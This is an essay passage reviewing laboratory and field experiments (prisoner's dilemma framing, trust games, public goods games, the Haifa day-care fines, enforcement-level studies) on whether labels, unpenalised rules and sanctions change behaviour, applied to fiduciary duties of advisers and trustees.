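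Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, in *The Name of the Game* (2004), had American students play a seven-round prisoner's dilemma. Half heard it called the "Community Game" and half the "Wall Street Game". People who knew the students had picked out some as likely cooperators and others as likely defectors, but those reputations were useless for predicting who would cooperate. The "Community" players cooperated about 35 percentage points more, according to the review of such experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). Liberman and colleagues also ran a version with Israeli pilots and their instructors, where the name again had a much larger effect than people had predicted.

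*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes an earlier result of this kind, from a 1974 study in which players cooperated more if they thought the game represented "international negotiations" than if they thought it represented "economic bargaining".

Later experiments have found weaker effects. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) compared a "Community Game" with a "Stock Market Game" and found a difference in cooperation of 18.5 points among 448 players. Liberman and colleagues had only 48 players, so the larger study probably gives the better estimate. Another experiment, with 204 players, found a difference of about 11 points. In a comparison of "Community" with "Banker", cooperation was about 9 points higher under the "Banker" name. Studies of games with more than two players mostly found no clear effect. None of the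 earlier studies that compared a loaded name with a neutral description found a significant difference.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports a new experiment, with 188 participants in Zurich. Each player in a group of four had 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point returned only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. In a single round, the game's name made no significant difference. Players contributed an average of 11.2 points in the "Community Game" and 11.5 in the "Wall Street Game". When they then played ten rounds with new partners each time, the averages were 11.2 and 7.4, mainly because cooperation declined under the "Wall Street" name. A name can matter, but its effect varies a lot from one game to another.

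### Whether a name changes what people want

A friendly name could make players want to cooperate. It could also make them expect the other player to cooperate, which matters because many people are happy to cooperate but hate being the only one who does.

Some arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Take a player who would feel bad about exploiting a cooperative partner, and suppose that the bad feeling is worth $3. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator then brings $5 − $3 = $2. If the player thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other will cooperate, the two choices are worth:

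Cooperate: 0.4 × $3 = $1.20

Defect: 0.4 × $2 + 0.6 × $1 = $1.40

The player defects. If a friendlier name raises the expected chance of cooperation to 60 percent, cooperating is worth $1.80 and defecting $1.60, so the player cooperates, even though the player's conscience is no stronger than before. If a player's conscience is worth m dollars, where m is above 2, the player cooperates in this game when the chance of meeting a cooperator is greater than 1/(m − 1).

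If the players instead move one after the other and the first cooperates, the second knows this before choosing. Cooperating is worth $3 and defecting $2, so the same player cooperates whatever the game is called. The name could change this choice only by changing the player's conscience.

Ellingsen and colleagues tested this and found that the difference between the two names vanished when players moved in sequence or when only one of the two players controlled their own action. They concluded that the names work as coordination devices. "Community" gives both players a focal point, which affects their beliefs about each other but not their preferences.

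The dictator game is a still simpler test because the other person makes no move for the giver to predict. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, labelled dictator games differently and found that the labels did not affect how much people gave.

The Zurich experiment included a similar check. Participants stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, so they did not have to guess what the others would give. The "Wall Street" players promised slightly more than the "Community" players. The difference was only just statistically significant and may well be a fluke, but it gives no support to the idea that a warm name makes people want to help.

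This counts against the simplest version of Blair and Stout's theory, because a fiduciary moves second. An adviser chooses a fund after the client has handed over the savings, so the adviser, like the second player, knows that the other person has cooperated. If the word "fiduciary" works only as "Community" did in the experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues, it should have little effect on the adviser.

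The fiduciary title could still affect the client, who moves first and has to guess how the adviser will behave. Clients may already be too ready to think well of others. In experiments where the same people took both roles, those who would return a favor were also more likely to take the first risk. *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2009) attributes this largely to people's habit of expecting others to behave as they would themselves. An honest client is therefore inclined to expect an honest adviser, and a reassuring title may strengthen that expectation. If the title makes clients more trusting without making advisers more trustworthy, it mostly helps dishonest advisers. Williams's worry that fiduciary language misleads shareholders is a version of this problem.

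### How a label might still reach the fiduciary

Labels may still make advisers more trustworthy. Advisers know what the client has done, but not what the client expects in return. Many people dislike disappointing others, especially people who were counting on them, which economists call guilt aversion. If a public label raises clients' expectations, and advisers know that it does, an adviser may need a larger bribe to sell the commission fund. Schwab's advertisements about fiduciary advisers could have had this effect on advisers who knew their clients had read them.

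*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports an experiment consistent with this possibility. Players in a repeated game moved in sequence, and the game's name still changed how much they contributed. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected from others and what they thought others expected from them. However, players contributed more under "Wall Street" than under "Community", so lawmakers who hope to use a name in this way would first need to find out what their audience associates with it.

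Other studies used labels that described the relationship between the players, which is closer to what fiduciary law does. Terence Burnham, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith (2000) ran a trust game in which the instructions called the other player either "partner" or "opponent". Players who had been trusted were roughly twice as likely to honor that trust when the word was "partner". The game was repeated, so expectations about later rounds may have contributed to this difference.

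Lee Cronk (2007) ran trust games with Maasai men in Kenya and told half of them that it was an *osotua* game. Osotua is a bond between people who may ask each other for help when they are in need, but only for what they need. Under that name, senders passed less and receivers returned less. So the receivers, who moved second, did respond to the name of a real relationship, in line with its particular rules. "Fiduciary" may be more like "osotua" than like "Community", at least for people who have learned what it requires. It may have no effect on an adviser who has never thought about the term.

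The Zurich experiment points in a similar direction. Before the games, the researchers measured how much weight each participant gave to another person's earnings. Those who gave it a good deal of weight mostly kept up their contributions in the "Community Game", giving 76 percent of their points in the first round and 67 percent in the tenth. Under the "Wall Street" name, similar participants' contributions fell from 49 percent to about 29 percent. The more selfish participants cut their contributions over time under every name. The researchers suggest that the "Community" name made kind people more likely to act on their kindness, without making anyone kinder. If fiduciary language works like this, it will have the most effect on advisers who already care about their clients, but clients have more to fear from those who don't.

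### Playing with a client's money

The standard trust game also differs from a fiduciary relationship because the person deciding whether to trust is risking their own money. Kvaløy and Luzuriaga changed this in an experiment with 180 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway. In half the games, the sender managed 100 kroner, about 14 euros, that belonged to an absent and anonymous client. The sender got a fixed 100 kroner, and anything the receiver returned went to the client.

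| | Sender's own money | A client's money |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 100 kroner | 65 | 59 |
| Average amount returned, in kroner | 78 | 51 |
| Average share of the money received that receivers returned | 42% | 31% |
| Average final amount for the owner of the money, in kroner | 113 | 92 |

The senders risked about as much of the client's money as others risked of their own, since the difference between 65 and 59 kroner could easily be chance. But the receivers returned significantly less when the money belonged to a client. As a result, the average client would have done better if the sender had passed on nothing.

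Kvaløy and Luzuriaga explain this through reciprocity. Someone who risks their own money on a stranger is being kind, and the stranger can reward them. A sender who risks a client's money gives up nothing, and any money the receiver returns goes to the client, so it cannot reward the sender. The receivers apparently cared less about the client, who had more to lose but had done nothing for them.

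The whole drop came from women, whose average return fell from 44 to 25 percent of what they received, while men returned slightly more than before. The overall drop is a safer finding than the difference between the sexes, because only 14 men were receivers in the games with a client and earlier studies had mostly found women to be at least as reciprocal as men.

The sender controlled a client's money, as a fiduciary does, but earned a flat fee and could not profit at the client's expense. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about care and very little about loyalty. The receiver was the one tempted to profit at the client's expense, and was more like a fund manager investing pension members' savings that their trustees had handed over.

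Many beneficiaries are in the client's position. A child does not choose the trustee a parent or grandparent appointed, and most pension members have never met the people who invest for them. Good conduct that depends on gratitude for being trusted is likely to be weakest toward these people. Fiduciary law requires loyalty to them anyway. The experiment can't show whether such a requirement would have closed the gap, because nobody told the receivers that they owed the client anything.

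### What the games leave out

The trust game's most important omission is expertise. The sender knows that the receiver got three times the amount sent and can see how much came back. A client whose savings grew by 4 percent may have no idea that a better adviser would have earned 6 percent. Advisers who pick the commission fund can therefore tell the client, and perhaps themselves, that it was a reasonable choice, an excuse that no receiver has.

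Most trust games also last a few minutes and involve strangers, while advisers and clients may know each other for twenty years. An adviser could grow fond of a client in that time, or could get used to taking a little more each year. A single session can't show whether people would internalize a norm over many years, or whether they would still respond to a label after seeing it every working day.

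The stakes are small too. A receiver in Stavanger could feel decent by giving up the price of a sandwich. Blair and Stout themselves expect people to act more selfishly when they have more to lose by behaving well, so results with 14 euros are a poor guide to what a trustee will do with a fortune.

The games also set a much lower standard than the law does. Nobody tells receivers how much they ought to return, and researchers count returning 37 percent as fairly trustworthy. A trustee who handed over 37 percent of a trust fund and kept the rest would be stealing. The receiver chooses how much of a windfall to share, while the trustee is bound by a rule that the fund belongs to someone else. To show what such a rule adds, an experiment has to give one to some of its players.

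## Rules with no penalty behind them

A law has an expressive effect if its message changes behavior, apart from any penalty. Economists have looked for this effect by giving players in laboratory games a rule, with a tiny penalty or none for breaking it. The results depend a good deal on the game. The best-known theory of expressive law applies to disputes between people who both want to avoid a fight, so it doesn't cover a fiduciary tempted to cheat in secret.

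### How an announcement can settle a dispute

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the law professor Richard McAdams (2000) begins with drivers in a country that has no custom about which side of the road to use. He explains that the government need only announce "Drive on the right" to create a focal point. Each driver then expects the others to drive on the right and has every reason to join them, even if there are no police.

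The idea of focal points comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not arrange it beforehand. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. An outsider can also supply the focal point. In a later experiment, pairs of players had to settle on one of three equally good outcomes. They succeeded 40 percent of the time on their own and 98 percent of the time after the experimenters recommended an outcome.

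Legal disputes involve more conflict than that, because each side wants a different outcome. McAdams models them with the Hawk-Dove game, in which two people want the same thing but a fight would cost each of them more than giving in. Suppose two neighbors, A and B, claim the same strip of land, and each can insist or yield. The first number in each cell is A's payoff in dollars and the second is B's.

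| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| A insists | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither neighbor can do better by changing only their own choice. Either neighbor would gain by insisting if both yield, or by yielding if both insist, so neither of those outcomes is stable. The only stable outcomes are the two in which one insists and the other yields, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other.

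A's best choice therefore depends on what A expects. If A thinks B will insist with probability q, the two choices are worth:

A insists: 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

A yields: 1 − q

A should yield if the probability that B will insist, q, is above one half. Suppose a judge with no enforcement power announces that the land is B's, and this leads A to put q at 70 percent. A can then expect to gain $0.30 by yielding and lose $0.10 by insisting, so A yields, even if A thinks the judge was wrong. B expects this and insists.

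McAdams gives the real example of medieval Iceland, which had courts but no police or sheriffs. The winner of a case had to gather relatives and carry out the judgment by force. McAdams suggests that a ruling still mattered because it let both families guess which side would fight and which would back down.

A bystander who waves cars through a jammed intersection has the same power, so the effect is not special to law. Law has an advantage because it is public and often provides the only official message on a question. But players resist announcements that always favor the same side. In another experiment, players could split a sum equally or unequally. When the experimenters recommended the same unequal split every time, more than half the players stuck with the equal one. When the recommendations alternated between favoring one side and the other, everyone eventually followed them.

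An announcement also works only if its audience expects others to heed it. New Rambler Review's *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of McAdams's later book on the subject, notes that similar traffic signs work much better in some places than in others. Most drivers in the reviewer's hometown in India seem to treat stop signs as optional. In *Richard McAdams’ The Expressive Powers of Law*, the law professor Eric Posner raises a broader worry, that game-theoretic models of social norms "seemed to be able to explain too much". The focal-point theory at least makes a testable prediction.

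### Following a spinner

In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) had 95 students play the game in the table above for about nine rounds, with a new anonymous partner each time. In some sessions, a spinner pointed to one of the two stable outcomes before each round. In others, a fellow student acted as "leader" and wrote a recommendation on the blackboard. The researchers chose some leaders by lottery and others by quiz score, and secretly told them what to write so that their recommendations matched the spinner's. They told players in the instructions that they were free to ignore the message.

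| Source of the message | Share of choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lottery | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

The 51 percent baseline is the share of choices that happened to match what the message would have been. Every kind of message raised the rate significantly, but the difference between the two kinds of leader could easily be due to chance. Messages to yield had about as much influence as messages to insist, and the influence did not fade over the nine rounds. Players therefore yielded to strangers when a spinner they knew to be random indicated that they should.

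The recommendation also affected what participants thought others owed them, even though it had no authority. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated insisting partners as fair only if the message had recommended insisting.

This is good evidence for the claim in the theory that seems most doubtful, that words alone can settle a conflict. It's weaker evidence about law, because nobody mentioned a legal rule, and everyone saw the message just before choosing and knew that everyone else had too.

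### Whether a rule can change what people want

McAdams's drivers want the same things before and after the announcement. But the law-and-economics scholar Robert Cooter argued in articles published in 1998 and 2000 that law can also change people's values. In his account, people who have internalized a norm suffer a "guilt penalty" when they break it. This penalty is the m in the condition for a profitable breach, G > p × D + m. People have a reason to internalize norms because others prefer to deal with someone honest, and honesty is hard to fake for years. The state is too remote to judge anyone's character, but a clear law can help families, friends and colleagues agree on what deserves praise or blame.

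Eisenberg (1999), in *Corporate Law, Social Norms and Belief Systems*, accepts the idea of a guilt penalty but thinks it is incomplete, because people who have internalized a norm usually follow it as part of their character. Most passengers on a crowded bus, for example, would never consider picking a pocket, so they don't weigh the guilt against the likely contents of the wallet. Similarly, an adviser who had internalized the norm would not weigh the $80 commission against guilt or anything else.

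Another law professor, Matthew Adler, published a skeptical survey of expressive theories in 2000. Adler mainly argued against the moral claim that what a law expresses can make it right or wrong, whatever its consequences. People who object to an insulting statute may really be objecting to the harm it does, or to the way it treats some people worse than others. If a law's message matters because it changes behavior or hurts people, someone has to show that it has those effects. By this reasoning, Cardozo's "punctilio of an honor" deserves credit only if it makes some partner or trustee behave better.

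### Paying into a common pot

Public goods experiments are a harder test than Hawk-Dove, because a selfish player does best by keeping everything, whatever the others do. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, put 102 students into groups of three and gave each student 20 points. Each point a student put into a common pot returned half a point to every member, so putting in all 20 left a student 10 points worse off than keeping them.

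The rule required everyone to contribute everything. The severe version took 14 points from anyone who contributed less, which was enough to make contributing everything worthwhile. The mild version took only 4. The researchers imposed the rule on some students and let others vote on it by secret ballot. Each student made choices only once under each version, and nobody learned the results until the end.

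| | Average share of points paid in |
|---|---|
| No rule | 30% |
| Mild rule, imposed | 38% |
| Mild rule, passed by vote | 64% |
| Mild rule, voted down | 22% |
| Severe rule, imposed | 93% |
| Severe rule, passed by vote | 96% |

The mild rule made no significant difference when it was imposed, but contributions were much higher when the same rule, with the same penalty, was passed by a vote. Students who had voted for the rule paid in 62 percent of their points where it passed and only 17 percent where it failed. Those who had voted against it paid in 68 percent where it passed and 23 percent where it failed. These gaps suggest that the higher contributions did not come simply from cooperative people who voted for the rule and would have paid in anyway.

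Tyran and Feld attribute the difference to expectations. Students expected the other two members to pay in about 25 percent if neither had voted for the rule, and about 95 percent if both had. Many people will contribute if they think others will, and a vote is a sign of what others intend. McAdams and Nadler point out that such people are playing a coordination game. If keeping the points feels bad enough when everyone else is paying in, "everybody pays" becomes a stable outcome alongside "nobody pays", and the vote helps the group reach it.

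A profession that adopts its own code of conduct might gain something similar, since its members all benefit from its good reputation. The comparison is imperfect because the students were protecting a pot from which they would all be paid, while advisers who vote for a code are mainly protecting clients, who can't vote on it.

Galbiati and Vertova (2007), in *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, found that an imposed rule could also raise contributions. They had 108 students in Siena play in groups of six, again with 20 tokens each. Each token contributed gave every member 0.3 tokens. The instructions required a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, though students could still give less. Each student had a one-in-twelve chance of being inspected. Those inspected lost 1.2 tokens for every token they were below the minimum and gained 1.2 for every token above it.

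Each extra token a student contributed therefore returned 0.3 tokens from the pot and, on average, 1.2/12 = 0.1 from the inspection, a net loss of 0.6 whether the minimum was 0, 4 or 16. A purely selfish student should have ignored the minimum and contributed nothing.

| Minimum required | Average payment | Payment expected from others | Average payment when told what others would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
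| 0 tokens | 8.30 | 9.44 | 7.81 |
| 4 tokens | 9.36 | 8.69 | 10.31 |
| 16 tokens | 15.05 | 14.67 | 12.62 |

Raising the minimum from 0 to 16 increased payments by about four-fifths, partly because students facing the high minimum expected others to pay more. To remove the effect of these expectations, Galbiati and Vertova asked the students how much they would pay at each possible average payment by the group, from 0 to 20. The students still offered more when the minimum was higher, which Cooter's theory explains but McAdams's doesn't.

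The evidence is not conclusive. The researchers ran only one session for each minimum, so part of the difference may come from something peculiar to a session. The students may also have wanted to please whoever wrote the instructions.

An imposed rule failed in Tyran and Feld's experiment but succeeded in Siena, and one likely reason is the wording. Tyran and Feld called the penalty a "deduction", which sounds like a price, whereas the Siena experimenters stressed in their instructions that a minimum was required. The Siena students could also earn a reward for exceeding the minimum.

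The effect seems to wear off. In *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (2008), Galbiati and Vertova reported that when players repeated the game, higher minimums again raised payments but could not keep them from declining. An unexpected increase in the minimum temporarily raised payments, and an unexpected cut did not change the downward trend. In later experiments, reported in *How laws affect behavior* (2014), they found a sizeable effect even when the requirement had no incentive behind it. Adding incentives too weak to sway a selfish player made the requirement much better at sustaining cooperation. A small penalty may work partly as a sign that the rule is serious.

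*Laws and Norms* uses a game that is closer to the temptation a fiduciary faces. Participants could take an action that benefited them but might cause a loss to a stranger. The paper compares having no law with rules that make people pay for such losses, including versions enforced too weakly to deter a selfish person. It concludes that liability rules strengthen concern for others. Strict liability, under which people owe damages for any harm they cause, seemed to strengthen it more than a rule that applied only when the action did more harm than good overall.

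### Learning that nobody will enforce the rule

The players in these games knew from the start how weak the penalty was, but many fiduciaries begin with a vague belief that the law will punish a breach and learn later that it probably won't. Kim's *Can Mandating Corporate Social Responsibility Backfire?* (2021) studied rules that require companies to consider their effects on society. In one experiment, which DeMott describes, people played corporate managers making purchasing decisions. Once they learned that the mandate was unenforceable, their choices became less socially responsible. The decline was larger among subjects who attributed their decisions to the mandate.

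So a rule can lose some of its influence when people learn that breaking it carries no penalty, even though its wording hasn't changed. This counts against the theory that duties work mainly by describing a role. A director who learns how rarely Delaware judges award damages is in a similar position to Kim's managers, except that a director also has a reputation to lose.

Rules also affect the people watching. Kim (2024), in *Expecting Corporate Prosociality*, ran two studies with nearly 1,300 participants. Those taught that companies should only maximize profit were less likely to sign a real petition against Amazon than those taught that companies can and should care about society. Clients who have learned that an adviser owes them loyalty may likewise complain about conduct that other clients would tolerate.

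### Disclosure and secret self-dealing

For an adviser who cares only about money and expects no consequences, the only stable choice is to sell the commission fund for the extra $80. Announcing a rule without a penalty doesn't change that, because there is no other stable choice for the adviser to move to.

Guilt makes an adviser's choice a coordination problem, which a focal point can help solve, only if the guilt depends on what other people do. An adviser who would feel $100 worth of guilt regardless of what others do recommends the cheap fund anyway. Suppose instead that the guilt is worth $120 × s, where s is the share of colleagues who recommend the cheap fund. The adviser is then loyal if s is above two-thirds, so an office stays as it is whether everyone is loyal or everyone sells the commission fund. If a public rule raises the adviser's estimate of s from 50 to 75 percent, the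 guilt rises from $60 to $90 and the adviser switches to the cheap fund. News that most colleagues ignore the rule would have the opposite effect.

Repeated dealings can also create a second stable outcome. If clients return every year and can eventually see what they paid, an adviser may give up $80 now to keep their business. The adviser has this incentive only if he or she expects clients to leave over a hidden commission, so it helps if advisers and clients share an idea of what counts as betrayal.

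Disclosure is where a focal point has most to offer. An honest adviser who has to disclose a conflict may not know how much detail the client expects. The adviser could give a general notice that some funds pay commissions, or could state the dollar amount for each fund. The client could ask about commissions, or could rely on the adviser to mention any that matter. The payoffs might look like this, with the adviser's first:

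| | Client asks | Client relies on the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser gives a general notice | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Adviser states the amount | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The worst result is the misunderstanding at the top right, where the client hears no figure and assumes there is no commission, and the honest adviser later looks like a cheat. At the bottom left, they waste time repeating the same information. The other two outcomes are stable. The one where the adviser states the dollar amount is better for both, but the client should rely on the adviser only if the chance of hearing the amount is above 50 percent. A rule that advisers must state the amount before the client decides could raise the client's estimate above that level, even without a penalty.

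This works because the adviser dislikes misleading the client. Suppose a dishonest adviser gets 5 instead of 0 when the client wrongly assumes that there is no commission. The outcome in which the adviser discloses the dollar figure is then no longer stable, because the adviser gains by leaving the figure out. The rule may have made matters worse, since the client has stopped asking. It still has one advantage, which is that if the commission comes to light, the adviser can't plausibly claim to have thought that a general notice was enough.

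Secret self-dealing involves even less coordination than this. A trustee who manages farmland for a child might sell a field worth $500,000 for $400,000 to a company the trustee secretly owns. The rule against this is very clear, but even if every trustee knows it and expects other trustees to obey it, this trustee still gains $100,000. Nothing the child chooses can affect the result, and relatives who would make a scene don't know they have a reason to.

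Without a risk of discovery, only the trustee's conscience protects the field. In Siena, a rule made people somewhat more willing to give up small sums, which gives little reason to expect a rule to restrain a trustee when $100,000 is at stake. A trustee who regards stealing from a child the way Eisenberg's bus passengers regard picking pockets would never calculate whether it was worthwhile. But that trustee probably felt that way before becoming a trustee.

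## When penalties weaken or strengthen good faith

Most fiduciaries who break their duties face at least some chance of a penalty, but some experiments suggest that a small chance is not always better than none. Economists say that a penalty *crowds out* good faith if it weakens a person's own motive to act well, and *crowds in* good faith if it strengthens that motive.

Suppose the adviser who can earn $80 by selling the commission fund would give up $90 (m) to keep a clear conscience. With no penalty, the adviser recommends the cheap fund. A 25 percent chance of paying $100 adds an average penalty of $25. But if the penalty makes the adviser see the choice as a business risk, and m falls from $90 to $50, conscience and penalty together come to only $75, so the adviser sells the commission fund. A penalty makes a breach more tempting whenever it lowers m by more than the average penalty,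 p × D.

### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

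| Late pickups per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers that fined parents in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers that never did | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine had gone.

One explanation is that parents stopped seeing punctuality as a duty and treated the fine as the price of being late. Before the fine, late parents relied on a teacher's patience, which decent people try not to do too often. Afterwards, they were buying child care for roughly what a babysitter charged for half an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini saw a similar effect when they gave people questions from an IQ test. Those who could earn a tenth of a shekel for each right answer did worse than those who could earn nothing extra.

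But parents may instead have learned from the fine that the manager was lenient. Their contract said nothing about what would happen if they were late, so a parent who was late every week might have feared that the center would expel the child. A fine of 10 shekels suggested that the manager planned nothing worse. This also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents still knew that the manager was lenient. The price explanation accounts for this only if people who have once thought of something as for sale continue to do so. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation.

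Advisers could learn the same lesson. An adviser who had vaguely feared losing their career over a hidden commission would have less to fear after seeing a colleague pay $500 and carry on working. That adviser might behave worse even though their conscience had not changed.

The result may not generalize widely. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. People expected to be late less with the fine, and their moral view of lateness did not shift as the price explanation predicts. People may be bad at guessing how a fine would affect them, so the survey doesn't overturn the field study, but it is a reason not to assume that every small fine backfires.

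### When a penalty looks like an insult

The fine in the day-care study changed what lateness meant, and a fine can also change what people think of whoever imposed it. Fehr and Rockenbach's *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003) describes a trust game in which senders named the amount they wanted back. According to HealthDay's *It's a Matter of Trust*, senders typically passed about $7 of their $10, and receivers returned about 41 percent of the tripled money, or roughly $8.60.

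In another version, senders could also threaten a $4 fine for returning less than they had asked for. Receivers who faced the threat returned a smaller share. Fines that looked greedy eliminated almost all voluntary cooperation, but fines that seemed fair did not reduce it. A purely selfish receiver would return at most $4 to avoid a $4 fine, so a sender who lost the receiver's goodwill could not recover the $8.60 by threatening the fine.

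Two later experiments, both described in *Trust, Reciprocity and Rules* (Rietz, Schniter and colleagues, 2017), gave conflicting evidence on whether the harm comes from the insult. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) found that requiring a minimum contribution did harm only when another player chose to impose it. When the experimenters imposed the same minimum, people contributed about as much as with no minimum. Houser and colleagues (2008) let chance decide whether a fine applied, so that it could not be a sign of distrust. They found that the fine itself affected how much receivers returned, but the sender's intentions did not.

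If Falk and Kosfeld are right, fiduciary duty should do little harm, because legislators and judges, not clients, impose it on every adviser in the same position. An adviser therefore has no reason to feel insulted by a client over it. But if Houser and colleagues are right, a badly designed penalty could backfire no matter who imposed it.

### Why medium enforcement can be the worst

These experiments covered only a single decision or a few months. In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) studied how the level of enforcement affects honesty over time, and concluded that a moderately good legal system could be worse for honesty than a bad one.

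In their game, a homeowner decides whether to hire a builder. If the homeowner doesn't hire the builder, each gets $0.50. If the homeowner does and the builder does the job properly, each gets $1.50. If the builder cheats, a court catches the builder with probability p. A builder who is caught gets $1.20 after legal costs, and the homeowner still gets $1.50. A builder who isn't caught gets $2.50, and the homeowner gets $0.20.

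A builder who cares only about money cheats when

1.20p + 2.50(1 − p) > 1.50,

which is true if p is below 77 percent. A homeowner will hire even a known cheat when

1.50p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.50,

which is true if p is above 23 percent. Between these two levels, cheating pays and homeowners have no reason to check whom they are hiring.

| Chance that the court catches a cheat | Whom homeowners hire | Average earnings of a selfish builder | Earnings of an honest builder |
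|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Only builders who seem honest | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 50% | Anyone | $1.85 | $1.50 |
| 90% | Anyone | $1.50 | $1.50 |

With strong enforcement, selfish builders do the job properly because cheating would earn them only $1.33. With weak enforcement, they can't find work. With medium enforcement, they find work as easily as honest builders and earn more. Bohnet and colleagues assume that people gradually adopt the attitudes that earn more money. If so, honesty spreads under weak enforcement, dies out under medium enforcement, and doesn't change under strong enforcement.

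They tested this on 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard, who played nine rounds under neutral instructions that didn't mention builders or courts. In most sessions the students had a new partner every round. For the first three rounds, p was 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the session, and for the last six it was always 10 percent. In the early rounds, builders honored 86 percent of their contracts under strong enforcement (90 percent) and 32 percent under medium enforcement (50 percent). Once enforcement was weak for everyone, the share of contracts honored rose from 41 percent in round four to 77 percent in round nine. Of the 69 builders, 33 switched from cheating to honoring their contracts and stayed honest.

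The builders who switched gave up money, so profit doesn't explain the result, and concern for reputation doesn't explain it well either. In a separate session where the same two people played together throughout, every pair cooperated in round eight and none did in round nine, when no later rounds remained. But when partners changed, honesty was highest in the last round.

But the experiment did not reproduce the process the theory describes. Homeowners learned how many builders had been honest in the previous round, but not which ones, so an honest builder had no better chance of being hired than a cheat. The students playing builders may have been copying one another or trying not to frighten homeowners away. Weak enforcement also had a drawback, since about half of the homeowners still refused to hire anyone in the last round.

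The theory is also less encouraging for clients than for homeowners who can recognize a good builder. Bohnet and colleagues show that if the signs of honesty are too unreliable, cheats earn more than honest people even when enforcement is weak. Many clients can't tell a loyal adviser from one who is merely charming, and a child with a trust fund doesn't choose the trustee. Weaker enforcement would remove some of their protection without doing much to reward honesty.

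### Contracts and minimum standards

A penalty can also make the person it protects less trusting. Deepak Malhotra and J. Keith Murnighan (2002), whose experiments DeMott describes, compared binding contracts with nonbinding ones. People whose partners had cooperated under a binding contract attributed the cooperation to the contract, so they were less likely to trust those partners afterwards. A nonbinding contract made it easier to conclude that the partner was a decent person.

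Bohnet and Baytelman (2007), in *Institutions and Trust*, found a similar split between the two sides of the relationship. They asked 353 senior executives how they would play a trust game with an imaginary $100, first with an anonymous stranger and then with safeguards such as a conversation, repeated rounds, or the power to take away half the receiver's money. The safeguards generally made people more willing to trust and to repay trust. But they also made senders' trust depend less on their underlying generosity, as measured by a dictator game. Receivers showed no such weakening of the link between generosity and repayment. If real relationships work the same way, a legal duty may make clients rely less on goodwill without making advisers any less loyal. A client who had little basis for judging the adviser's goodwill loses little from that change.

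Formal agreements don't always drive out informal trust. DeMott also discusses Cathy Hwang's interviews with merger lawyers. The companies often work hard on a term sheet they know isn't binding, while also making binding promises about matters such as confidentiality. The final contract usually follows the term sheet closely. This shows that people can take an unenforceable promise seriously within a partly enforceable deal, though sophisticated businesses with lawyers on both sides are a poor model for an adviser and an inexperienced client.

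Minimum standards are a harder case because people can treat the minimum as all they owe. Rietz and colleagues compared the usual trust game with versions in which receivers had to return at least 10, 20 or 30 percent of the tripled money. Each version had 20 to 24 pairs of players.

| Required minimum | Average sent, out of $10 | Median share returned | Receivers who returned only the minimum | Senders' average gain or loss on money sent |
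|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.54 | 35% | 17% | −14% |
| 10% | $4.60 | 10% | 57% | −33% |
| 20% | $5.30 | 27.5% | 42% | −9% |
| 30% | $7.83 | 36% | 38% | +15% |

The 10 percent rule protected senders from losing everything, yet it left them worse off on average. Rietz and colleagues suggest people may reason that "the minimum must be good enough; otherwise it wouldn't be the minimum." The 30 percent rule helped senders because it forced receivers to return nearly as much as the senders had sent.

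Rietz and colleagues conclude that trust and reciprocity never recovered, even under the strictest rule. They measure trust by the money a sender could lose, which fell from $5.54 on average to $0.78, and reciprocity by what receivers returned above the required minimum. Both measures fall partly because the minimum itself lowers them. A receiver who always returned 35 percent would be counted as giving 35 points voluntarily with no rule, but only 5 under the 30 percent rule. The 10 percent rule is better evidence of crowding out, because receivers could still return much more than the minimum and most did not.

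The required minimum in the Siena experiment may have worked better because the instructions stressed the obligation, whereas Rietz and colleagues avoided the word "rule" and only listed what receivers could send. People may learn very little from a bare minimum about what a decent person would do. The duty of loyalty differs from the 10 percent rule because an adviser can't satisfy it by handing over a fixed share of the benefit. The danger of setting only a bare minimum is greater where lawmakers replace the general duty with a checklist, as Delaware partly did in 2025 for directors with a conflict of interest.

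### When enforcement and trust help each other

Law can also support good motives by protecting the people who have them. In a 2008 article in *Science*, which DeMott draws on for this point, the economist Samuel Bowles rejects the assumption that incentives leave moral motives unchanged. Incentives can damage those motives, but people who are willing to behave well may also hold back for fear of being "the sucker who is exploited by defectors". The threat of sanctions against cheats can reduce that fear. For example, an honest adviser who loses business to rivals with hidden commissions has reason to welcome enforcement, even if the adviser would stay honest without it.

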